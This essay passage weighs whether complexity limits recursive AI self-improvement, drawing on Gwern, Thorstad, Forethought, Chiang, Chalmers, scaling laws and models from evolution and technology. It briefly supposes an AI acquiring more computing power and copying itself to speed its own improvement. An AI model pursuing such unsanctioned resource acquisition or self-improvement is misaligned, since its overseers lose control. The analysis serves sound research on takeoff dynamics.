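Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to an older version of Naam's post, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. In the current version, the new AI is 1.41 times as intelligent as its designer. Both figures seem to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, since an AI 1.41 times as intelligent as the human team would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as an AI twice as intelligent as the team. Gwern objects that an AI could always copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent with very little effort. This is a good objection to the old figure, but it doesn't affect the current one.

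Gwern's objection about resources does affect this argument, because Naam gives every generation the same amount of computing power, whereas a capable AI could presumably get more. Suppose that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence and that twice as many copies do twice as much work. An AI with an intelligence of 2 would then need twice the original computing power to double its intelligence. Its successor would need four times the original amount to double again, and the next would need eight times. A thousandfold increase in computing power would allow ten doublings, taking intelligence from 2 to about 2,000. If difficulty grew with the cube, the same increase would allow only five, taking intelligence from 2 to 64.

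Gwern also sees no reason why the process should converge on a finite limit. The limit in Naam's model depends partly on the assumption that each AI designs its successor from nothing, so earlier work doesn't count. Engineers normally build on what they have. Suppose that reaching intelligence *I* still takes *I*^*p* units of work in total, but each AI only has to add to the work its predecessors did. If an AI works at a rate proportional to its intelligence, then

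$$\frac{d(I^p)}{dt} = cI, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{p}\,I^{\,2-p}.$$

With *p* = 2, intelligence grows at a constant rate, as in Tomasik's equation for human engineers. With *p* = 3, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Intelligence has no ceiling in either case, even with fixed computing power. Naam is still right that neither case produces runaway growth, since exponential growth requires *p* = 1 and faster growth requires a lower *p*.

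An AI that builds on its predecessors' work is also burdened with their legacy software. Starting again would remove that burden but would bring back something like Naam's ceiling.

Gwern doubts that the problems an AI has to solve are as hard as complexity theory makes them look. Mathematicians often prove that a problem is hard in the worst case, or hard to solve exactly, when a good approximation would do. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

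Gwern adds that modest gains can have large effects. Judging by their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94 per cent of games, and so in 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Gwern thinks each extra neuron probably brought less benefit than the last, but together they made an enormous difference to what people can do.

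These last examples show that AI could matter a great deal even if it levelled off somewhere above human ability, but not that AI is easy to improve. Gwern accepts that each improvement may take more resources than the last, but replies that an AI could supply them.

### Speed, copies and harder problems

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that improvements to AI could outpace their increasing difficulty for long. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.

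Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on semiconductors became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. An AI might find ideas faster than a person, but it would face the same dwindling supply of easy ones.

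Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. The steps that can't be sped up would limit the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction.

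Most of these objections would also apply to a simple AI, since ideas for improving a simple product can run out too. Thorstad also sets a very high standard for rapid improvement. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. His objections therefore concern whether AI is easy to improve, not whether it is easier to improve than a human mind.

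Supporters of a fast takeoff reply that AI workers can be faster and more numerous than human ones. Tomasik thinks this is perhaps the best argument against his view. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and it could also copy itself.

To see how much this could help, suppose that the next improvement to an AI would take human engineers a year and that each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. Engineers working 10,000 times faster would finish the first improvement in under an hour, and the fourteenth would take them about ten months. Human engineers would need over 16,000 years for all fourteen. But the fifteenth would take the fast engineers about 20 months, longer than human engineers would need for the first. Hanson similarly suggests, and Tomasik repeats, that faster minds might give a one-time boost without permanently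 raising the rate of growth.

The boost could renew itself if each improvement also increased the supply of AI labour. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out how this works, using a general growth equation that includes both of Tomasik's as special cases:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

With *r* = 0 growth is linear, with *r* = 1 it is exponential, and with *r* above 1 it is faster than exponential. In the version that matters here, *A* measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI research. The amount of AI labour is therefore *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power available. A standard model from economics then gives

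$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power stays constant, *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so growth is faster than exponential when *λ* is greater than *β*.

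For example, let *λ* be 0.6. Doubling efficiency then doubles the AI labour and raises its research output by about 52 per cent, but ideas also get harder to find. If *β* is 0.4, this offsets only part of the gain, and the percentage growth rate still rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling. If *β* is 0.8, the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent instead.

Forethought's paper describes this as really a model of an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, since the AIs become cheaper to run without necessarily becoming smarter. This helps the model avoid Tomasik's objection, because an AI that runs at half the cost doesn't have to be a more complex mind, whereas a more intelligent one might.

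Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 post in the Interconnects newsletter, that extra copies won't add a proportional amount of useful work. Copies of the same model tend to produce similar solutions, so much of their work is repetition. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem before long. In the model, this would mean a low *λ*.

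Lambert expects complexity to slow AI's improvement. AI agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product, he thinks more than 90 per cent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. This is close to Hanson's view that big systems improve through details, but Lambert adds that the details affect one another. He thinks AI is already helping to improve AI and will make 2026 feel like a huge step, but he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

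Forethought is more optimistic about how far the feedback loop could go. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Forethought also expects the explosion to fizzle out eventually, so it disagrees with the critics mostly about how much AI could improve before then.

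## Whether a system must be understood before it can be improved

An AI system's complexity matters most if nobody can improve the system without understanding it. A cook who knows no chemistry can improve a soup by adding salt and tasting it, but someone who doesn't know how a watch works is unlikely to fix it by moving the gears. Many critics of the complexity argument think a mind is more like the watch, and that people are unlikely to improve it without understanding how it works.

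### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's *Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to far exceed all human intelligence combined by around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into many small steps, which come down to these:

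1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. All of these routes require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
4. The more scientists learn about cognition, the harder it becomes to learn more.
5. So the software won't arrive by 2045.

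The fourth step is the complexity brake. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes Allen's explanation that as researchers go deeper, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and have to make their theories more complicated and revise what they thought they knew. Allen and Greaves didn't think the brake would last forever, since a brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys the laws of physics. But they expected it to slow AI research as well as neuroscience, because designing a mind from scratch would take many new theories, which can't be produced on a schedule.

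AI Impacts judged that Allen hadn't given enough evidence to settle the matter. Slow progress could still reach a distant goal by a particular date. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling sees complexity slowing progress in cancer research and macroeconomics too. One of his readers replied that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, so a good theory can sometimes overcome the problem.

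Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution and the environment individually refined every circuit in the brain, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the genome is too small for every circuit to have been refined individually. A rough calculation supports him. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to name the neuron at the end of one connection, so a full wiring list would need about 450 trillion bytes, while the genome holds about 750 million. Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to 50 million bytes, with about half of that for the brain, which is less than many software products. The rest of the detail has to come from repeated patterns and from learning, and he pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

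A short genome doesn't resolve Allen and Greaves's concern about how hard it is to work out what the brain does. Kurzweil's point about learning is more useful, because if learning fills in most of the detail, engineers may only need to understand the learning process.

Others attacked the third step directly. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that a detailed enough scan of a brain would think, even if nobody understood how it did so. Allen had said that a scan wouldn't be enough unless we also knew how the parts behave. So far the evidence favours Allen. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all their connections, but they still couldn't model its behaviour when *Your Book Review* (2023) discussed it.

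### Can anyone model a mind well enough?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Allen and Greaves. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that AI as intelligent as people is mathematically impossible.

They argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can build an adequate model of that system, because computers run algorithms and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Faster hardware won't help if nobody can build the model. They think nobody can build an adequate model of the human mind, because the mind is a "complex system" in a technical sense that differs from being complicated.

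A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but they follow fixed rules. According to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a complex system evolves, its interactions depend on one another and on the context, and it has no stable set of possible states. Its behaviour is also non-ergodic, which means that averages over time or space lose information about it, and non-Markovian, which means that it depends on more than the last step or two. In a conversation, for example, a remark can change the meaning of something said an hour ago. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that past data can't provide a reliable sample for learning what comes next. They do allow that such a system can be partly emulated, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare this to the way a weather forecast partly emulates the weather.

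Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most that no *known* mathematics can model a mind perfectly. He contrasts it with the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about minds. Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. People deal with a complex world using very incomplete knowledge of it, so an AI might do the same. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

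Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially away from reality. This is a serious problem for predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next month. It matters much less in conversation, because an AI only has to say something sensible, not predict what a particular person would have said. Even two sensible people would soon take the same conversation in different directions.

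Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that no mathematical model could capture the behaviour in human dialogues, so no program could emulate it. Language models, which now hold fluent conversations on almost any subject, are a fairly direct test of that claim. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, Landgrebe and Smith respond that these models don't know anything and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. Even if that is true, the 2019 claim was about behaviour, and it looks wrong. The complexity argument is also about what AI can do and how easily it gets better at it. Partial emulations can get much better, as weather forecasts have for decades.

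### Chiang's intelligence knobs

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more modest objection in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a *New Yorker* essay from March 2021. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion say a system could become smarter without anyone fully understanding how it works. Chiang replied that they are imagining hidden "intelligence knobs" that somebody only has to find and turn. He didn't know of many good candidates for these knobs.

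One candidate is faster hardware. Chiang imagined an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. He compared this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years to work only on a programming task. Most people wouldn't expect that person to come out with a design for a superhuman mind.

Chiang also asked how a person with an IQ of 300 would raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to his essay, suggests doing it one point at a time, in fifty steps. Smaller steps only help if they don't get much harder along the way. If each point took 10 per cent longer than the one before, the fiftieth would take about 107 times as long as the first.

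Chiang thought self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation, and de Vries agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*. People invent tools and techniques that help others invent more, although nobody's brain gets better.

### Evolution and extendible methods

Evolution improved brains without anyone understanding them. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that if a process with no foresight could produce human intelligence, people ought to be able to produce it much faster. He grants that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years, so it shows that minds can improve without being understood, but not that they can improve quickly.

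Chalmers thinks human-level AI would soon lead to something smarter if people built it by an "extendible method", meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because although it regularly produces human-level intelligence, parents can't have smarter children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since making an accurate emulation more accurate won't make it smarter. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. They wouldn't have to understand what the system had learned.

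Chalmers's argument makes understanding a system much less important to improving it, but his definition of an "extendible" method already includes the word "easily". The argument therefore can't establish whether AI is easy to improve, because someone who doubts that it is will also doubt that the method is extendible. His best evidence is that people have found ways to improve almost every program.

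An extendible method might also produce only limited improvement. To get from slightly superhuman AI to vastly superhuman AI, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how this could fail if a 10 per cent gain led to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would then never total more than about 21 per cent, however many generations followed.

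Loosemore and Goertzel argue that software complexity wouldn't be much of a bottleneck, but they don't dispute that a system must be understood before it can be improved. Loosemore says the "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion is an AI smart enough to understand its own design. He thinks a human-level AI would be, because at least some people would understand the design. He also requires that the AI be able to work in an AI research laboratory, which rules out a general-purpose household robot. That requirement partly answers Chiang, whose prisoner is only an average programmer.

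Today's researchers understand the code that trains an AI, but they can't explain most of what its weights do, despite progress in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. A human-level AI would start with the same gap in its knowledge. In 2011, by contrast, it was natural to assume that people would understand any AI they built. Both people and AI systems can meet Loosemore's prerequisite if it covers only the training code, but neither meets it yet if it covers the weights too.

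### What the scaling of language models shows

Language models are a good test of whether understanding is necessary, because developers made them enormously better without knowing how they worked. The usual measure of progress in training is the *loss*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. When they used computing power *C* efficiently, the relationship was roughly

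$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Training a language model with ten times as much computing power cuts its loss by about 11 per cent. This relationship was reliable enough for planning. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* argues that there was an intelligence knob, and that researchers had published a description of it more than a year before Chiang's essay. It calls compute the main knob that people have. Using more compute for training differs from the faster hardware in Chiang's example. Running a finished program a hundred times faster gives the same mind more time to think, while training with a hundred times the compute can produce a larger network that has learned from more data.

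Scaling is also strong evidence against the third step in Allen and Greaves's argument. They thought AI would need many new theories of cognition before it could have the flexibility of human thought. Developers instead used a general learning method and a great deal of text to build systems that could converse, translate and write programs.

Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, though. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or about a million times. A model trained with that much more computing power may be more than twice as good, because a small fall in loss can bring large gains in ability. But an AI that could improve only by getting a million times more computers wouldn't improve itself for long. The curve also predicts only average error, not which new abilities a larger model will have.

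A rapid feedback loop would therefore need better ways to use the same computers. Researchers have found some of these without understanding the models either. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their fitted formulas for the loss was

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

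where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of pieces of text, called tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The other two show how much the model loses by being too small or by seeing too little data.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Most of the avoidable part of that loss comes from having too little data. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computing power. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests despite being a quarter of the size.

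The researchers found a better setting without working out what any of Gopher's weights did. They treated the models as black boxes and measured what went in and what came out. They did need to understand how the training process responds to changes, but that is far easier to understand than the model it produces. An AI that could run experiments could do the same. This is a good answer to Chiang's claim that there are few candidates for a knob, but it leaves open how many remain and how much improvement each could bring.

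### Can a mind understand itself?

According to a saying attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. If the same were true of AI, a system could never become intelligent enough to understand itself, because each gain in intelligence would also give it more to understand.

Pugh's saying assumes that smarter minds are always harder to understand, and by enough to cancel out the extra intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter questions this in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). A giraffe's brain is far too weak to understand itself, but it probably works on much the same principles as a human brain. People might be just below or just above the intelligence needed to grasp those principles. If the principles stay the same as brains improve, a mind that keeps getting smarter should eventually understand them.

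Pugh must be right in one sense, because no mind can hold a complete record of itself in its memory and still have room to think about it. But an AI could keep the record on a disk and read a little at a time, as programmers do with software that is too long to memorise. It could also ignore most of the detail. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a balloonist has no use for the laws of motion of every atom in the balloon and would only be distracted by knowing them.

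An AI may not need to understand its own mind to build a better successor. It could improve the training code, which doesn't have to grow in proportion to what the model learns. Pugh's puzzle would then apply to the weights, which neither the AI nor its human colleagues would edit by hand.

Even when the whole system must be understood, several minds can divide the work. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner. Loosemore expects that people could copy an expert AI to create an instant community of experts, and that many research problems would split into parts that the copies could work on separately.

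How well this works depends on coupling. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts and each copy of an AI can think about only ten at once. If every part works independently, a hundred copies can cover the system. If any two parts might affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to check. Each copy can check the 45 pairs among its ten parts, so checking them all takes at least 11,100 copies, or fewer if each copy checks several groups of parts in turn. If the effects involve three parts at a time, the minimum rises to almost 1.4 million copies. An AI company might manage that, provided the copies don't all have the same blind spots. But no copy could think through an effect that depends on eleven parts at once, unless one of them found a way to treat several parts as a single unit. The copies could still change those parts, test the result and keep whatever worked.

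## What theory says about complexity and the rate of improvement

Evolution improves organisms roughly by trying changes and keeping whatever works, and many industries lower their costs in much the same way. Researchers in both fields have built mathematical models of this process, which can be used to test the complexity argument's first premise, that simpler systems are easier to improve. Complexity does slow improvement in these models, mainly through coupling, which means that changing one part affects others.

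### Fisher's geometric model

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the biologist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random mutation is to make an organism better adapted. He pictured the organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait that natural selection acts on. The best combination of traits is another point, a distance *z* away. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

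Let *θ* be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the best point. By the law of cosines, the mutation helps only if

$$\cos\theta > \frac{r}{2z}.$$

If *r* is a tenth of *z*, the angle has to be less than about 87 degrees. On a flat page, nearly half of all directions meet this condition. But in a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one that matters. The typical size of cos *θ* is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of traits. This is 0.32 for 10 traits, well above the required 0.05, but only 0.03 for 1,000 traits.

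Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher’s Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives the resulting chance that a mutation helps, for more than about ten traits:

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *r*/*z* = 0.1, about 44 per cent of mutations help an organism with 10 traits, 31 per cent help one with 100, and 6 per cent help one with 1,000. With 10,000 traits, the figure is about three in ten million.

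The chance also depends on how much room there is for improvement. If the organism with 1,000 traits were ten times as far from its best point, the same mutations would help 44 per cent of the time. In experiments with viruses that infect bacteria, Tenaillon reports, up to 20 per cent of mutations were beneficial in very badly adapted strains, while researchers detected none in well-adapted strains. A complex system that nobody has tuned can therefore be easier to improve than a simple one already close to its best. Room for improvement may be a better reason than simplicity to expect AI software to be easier to improve than a brain, because evolution has been tuning brains for hundreds of millions of years and engineers have worked on AI for only a few decades.

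### Orr's cost of complexity

Fisher's formula gives the chance that a mutation helps, but not how fast a population improves. Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, worked out this rate and found that complexity slows adaptation considerably more than Fisher's analysis suggested. The rate falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of traits. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, and each one brings a smaller gain, which makes it more likely to die out by chance before it spreads. In Orr's equations, when a mutation's size is a tenth of the distance to the optimum (*r*/*z* = 0.1), going from 10 traits to 1,000 makes adaptation about 2,000 times slower, although the share of helpful mutations falls only about eightfold.

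Engineers avoid part of this slowdown. Once a reliable test has shown that a change to a program works, they can keep it, so good changes don't die out by chance. With that chance loss removed from the calculation, going from 10 traits to 1,000 makes the average trial about 130 times less productive, or 100 times if the engineers also make their changes ten times smaller. Progress per trial is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of traits, which is still a large slowdown.

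But *n* in these models is both the number of traits an organism has and the number each mutation affects, because Fisher assumed that every mutation affects every trait. Biologists call this universal pleiotropy. In the building with 10,000 thermostats, each change affects only one room, so adding rooms doesn't make a small adjustment less likely to help.

Most real genes affect only a small fraction of traits. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, found this by analysing large numbers of yeast, roundworm and mouse mutants. They also found that genes and traits fall into modules. Genes that affect more traits tend to affect each one more strongly, which offsets part of the slowdown Orr described. They calculated that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, a later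 review by Zhang (2023), also concludes that most genes affect few traits.

Modules reduce how much complexity slows adaptation, but they don't remove the effect. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a study by the biologists John Welch and David Waxman, who added modules to Orr's model. Adaptation sped up if one trait was badly adapted, but could slow down if all the traits were equally badly adapted.

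Modularity helps an engineer who can find the faulty part far more than it helps evolution. Suppose an organism has 1,000 traits in 100 modules of ten, each mutation affects one module, and only one module needs fixing. A random mutation hits that module once in a hundred times and then helps 44 per cent of the time, so fewer than one mutation in 200 helps. Without modules, 6 per cent of mutations would help, but their gains would be much smaller, so average progress per mutation is slightly better with modules. Someone who knew which module was at fault could aim every change at it and improve the organism a hundred times as fast.

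The evidence that complexity slows adaptation in real organisms is still thin. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, compared mice, fruit flies and yeast, and found slower adaptation in the more complex species. That agrees with Orr, but three species are a very small sample. Fisher's model fitted the variation in the effects of mutations better when they measured complexity gene by gene, using features such as how many other proteins a gene's protein interacts with.

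Organisms also behave as if they had surprisingly few traits. The estimates Tenaillon collects for viruses, bacteria, yeast and roundworms range from less than one effective dimension to about 40. The bacterium *E. coli* has over 4,000 genes, but the estimates for it are 9 and 26. Counting an organism's parts would be a very misleading way to judge how hard the organism is to improve.

### Coupled components in technology

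McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, separate coupling from size more clearly. They model a technology as *n* components, each with its own cost. Changing one component can change the costs of others. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, it may also have to pack and store its goods differently. In the simplest version of the model, every component affects *d* components, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

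1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the *d* components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total, and otherwise go back to the old design.

Coupling slows progress because several random draws have to turn out well together. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and every component's cost is already a tenth of the maximum. One attempt in ten lowers the cost of a component that affects only itself, but only about one in 940 lowers the total cost of a group of four components that change together.

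After many attempts *t*, the total cost *c* follows a power law:

$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d^*)}.$$

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely and is higher when low costs are rarer. The design complexity, *d*\*, equals *d* if every component affects the same number of components. The table shows how much design complexity matters when *γ* = 1.

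| Design complexity *d*\* | Cost left after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost left after 10,000 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 1/10,000 |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many | 1/100 |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 1/22 |
| 4 | 84% | 16 times as many | 1/10 |

The exponent doesn't depend on the number of components. A larger design improves more slowly at first, because the attempts are spread over more components, but in the long run it improves at the same rate as a smaller design with the same coupling.

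Coupling can greatly slow improvement, even between designs of the same size. Suppose two designs each have four components, all starting at their maximum cost. In the uncoupled design, no component affects any other, while in the coupled design, changing any component changes all four. After 10,000 attempts, the uncoupled design costs about 1/2,500 of its starting cost, and the coupled design about 1/20. The coupled design would need roughly 2.5 trillion attempts to reach 1/2,500.

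Real designs have some components that affect many others and some that affect few. A heavily coupled component isn't necessarily a problem if there is another way to improve it. Suppose that changing a car's engine forces changes in nine other components, but changing the fuel pump forces a change only in the engine. The engine can then improve through the group of two instead of the group of ten. McNerney and colleagues therefore define design complexity as

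$$d^* = \max_i \, \min_{j} \, d_j,$$

where the minimum is over all the components *j* that affect component *i*, including *i* itself, and *d*ⱼ is the number of components that *j* affects. Each component improves at the pace of its easiest route, and the slowest component eventually sets the pace for the whole design. If one component is much slower than the rest, it comes to account for most of the cost, and progress then consists of long waits and occasional large jumps.

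### Does the model fit real technologies?

McNerney and colleagues show power laws fitted to the historical costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. In many industries, costs fall to about 80 per cent of their previous level each time total production doubles. The model gives this figure if *γd*\* is about 3. But nobody has a good independent way to measure *γ*, so some value of it would fit almost any rate of progress. The curves support the model's general shape, but they don't show that coupling makes some technologies improve slowly. When the paper was published in a journal in 2011, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team was moving on to test the model on many different technologies.

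Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, describe their study as the first empirical test of the link between coupling and the rate of improvement. They studied 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. To estimate coupling, they counted words such as "prevent", "fail" and "undesirable" in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology. Inventors often use these words when one part of a design causes trouble for another. Aircraft patents had the most of these words and CT scanner patents had the fewest.

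Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation. It stayed positive in each of 20 random samples of 14 technologies, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81. This is decent evidence for the model, but word counts are a crude measure of coupling, and fast-improving technologies may share other traits.

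Basnet and Magee also describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument for why some technologies are more coupled than others. Machines such as aircraft engines handle a lot of power, so their parts heat, shake and strain one another whether or not the designers want them to. Computer chips handle information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts almost completely. By this reasoning, software should be even easier to divide into separate parts. Programmers can choose how much coupling a program has, although they often end up with far more than they wanted.

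### What happens to software as it grows

In McNerney's model, coupling stays the same as the technology improves, but in large programs it often changes. Starting in 1974, the computer scientists Meir Lehman and Les Belady proposed a series of laws of software evolution. Their law of increasing complexity holds that a program gets more complex as people change it, unless they work to keep it simple. Programmers often call the result code rot, because the program becomes harder to change usefully.

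Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described Lehman and Belady's study of successive releases of one large operating system in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). They found that the number of modules grew steadily, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. This looks like an increase in coupling as well as in size. In McNerney's model, an increase in coupling could slow improvement considerably. If *γ* = 1 and a program's design complexity rises from 2 to 4, halving its remaining cost takes 16 times as many attempts instead of four times as many.

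Lehman didn't think the law applied to every program. Software that sorts a list of numbers has an exact specification, and once it works, nobody needs to keep adding to it. The law is about software that does a job in the real world, where people's needs keep changing. It doesn't require the programmers to be human, and some evidence suggests that code written by AI grows more complex too.

Later studies of Lehman's law give mixed results. *Complexity and technological evolution* reviews several of them and reports that programs generally grow over time, both in lines of code and in number of modules. One measure of coupling may rise in absolute terms, but not as a share of all possible connections between modules. The review treats this share as the proper test of complexity.

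The share of possible connections between modules that a program actually has can be a misleading guide to how easy it is to improve. Suppose a program grows from 100 modules, each of which affects four others, to 1,000 modules, each of which affects ten others. The share falls from about 4 per cent to about 1 per cent, but a programmer who changes a module now has to consider ten others instead of four. In McNerney's model, improvement slows as this number rises, so a program can become harder to improve even as the share falls.

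Programmers can remove some of this complexity but not all of it. In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential. Accidental complexity comes from how people write programs, for example in a clumsy language or with three slightly different copies of the same code. Essential complexity comes from the problem the program has to solve. A program that calculates income tax has to contain the tax rules, however well it is written.

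Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single new technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing every accidental difficulty would achieve that only if those difficulties took up at least nine-tenths of programmers' time, and he thought earlier tools had already dealt with the worst of them. An AI programmer could exceed this limit by also being better at the essential part, which none of the tools Brooks had in mind could do.

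Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, found something like essential complexity in artificial neural networks. They used simulated evolution to train networks of between 4 and 19 nodes to reproduce curves of varying difficulty, then measured each network's complexity in Fisher's sense, as the number of independent traits under selection. This complexity depended mainly on how difficult the curve was. Networks of different sizes trained on the same curve ended up about equally complex, and the larger ones reproduced it more accurately.

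These networks were tiny, and each had only one curve to learn. If the result holds more generally, though, an AI that could do everything a person can might be about as complex as a person in Fisher's sense, however short its training code was. Keeping such a system small to make it easier to improve would also be a mistake, since the larger networks in the experiment improved more.

Coupling therefore matters more than size, and the first premise of the complexity argument is roughly right only if "simpler" means less coupled.

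### Searching with a sense of direction

Both mathematical models assume blind trials, which is their main weakness. Fisher's mutations go in random directions, and McNerney's components get random new costs. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on knowledge of science, engineering and earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange of ideas between science and technology.

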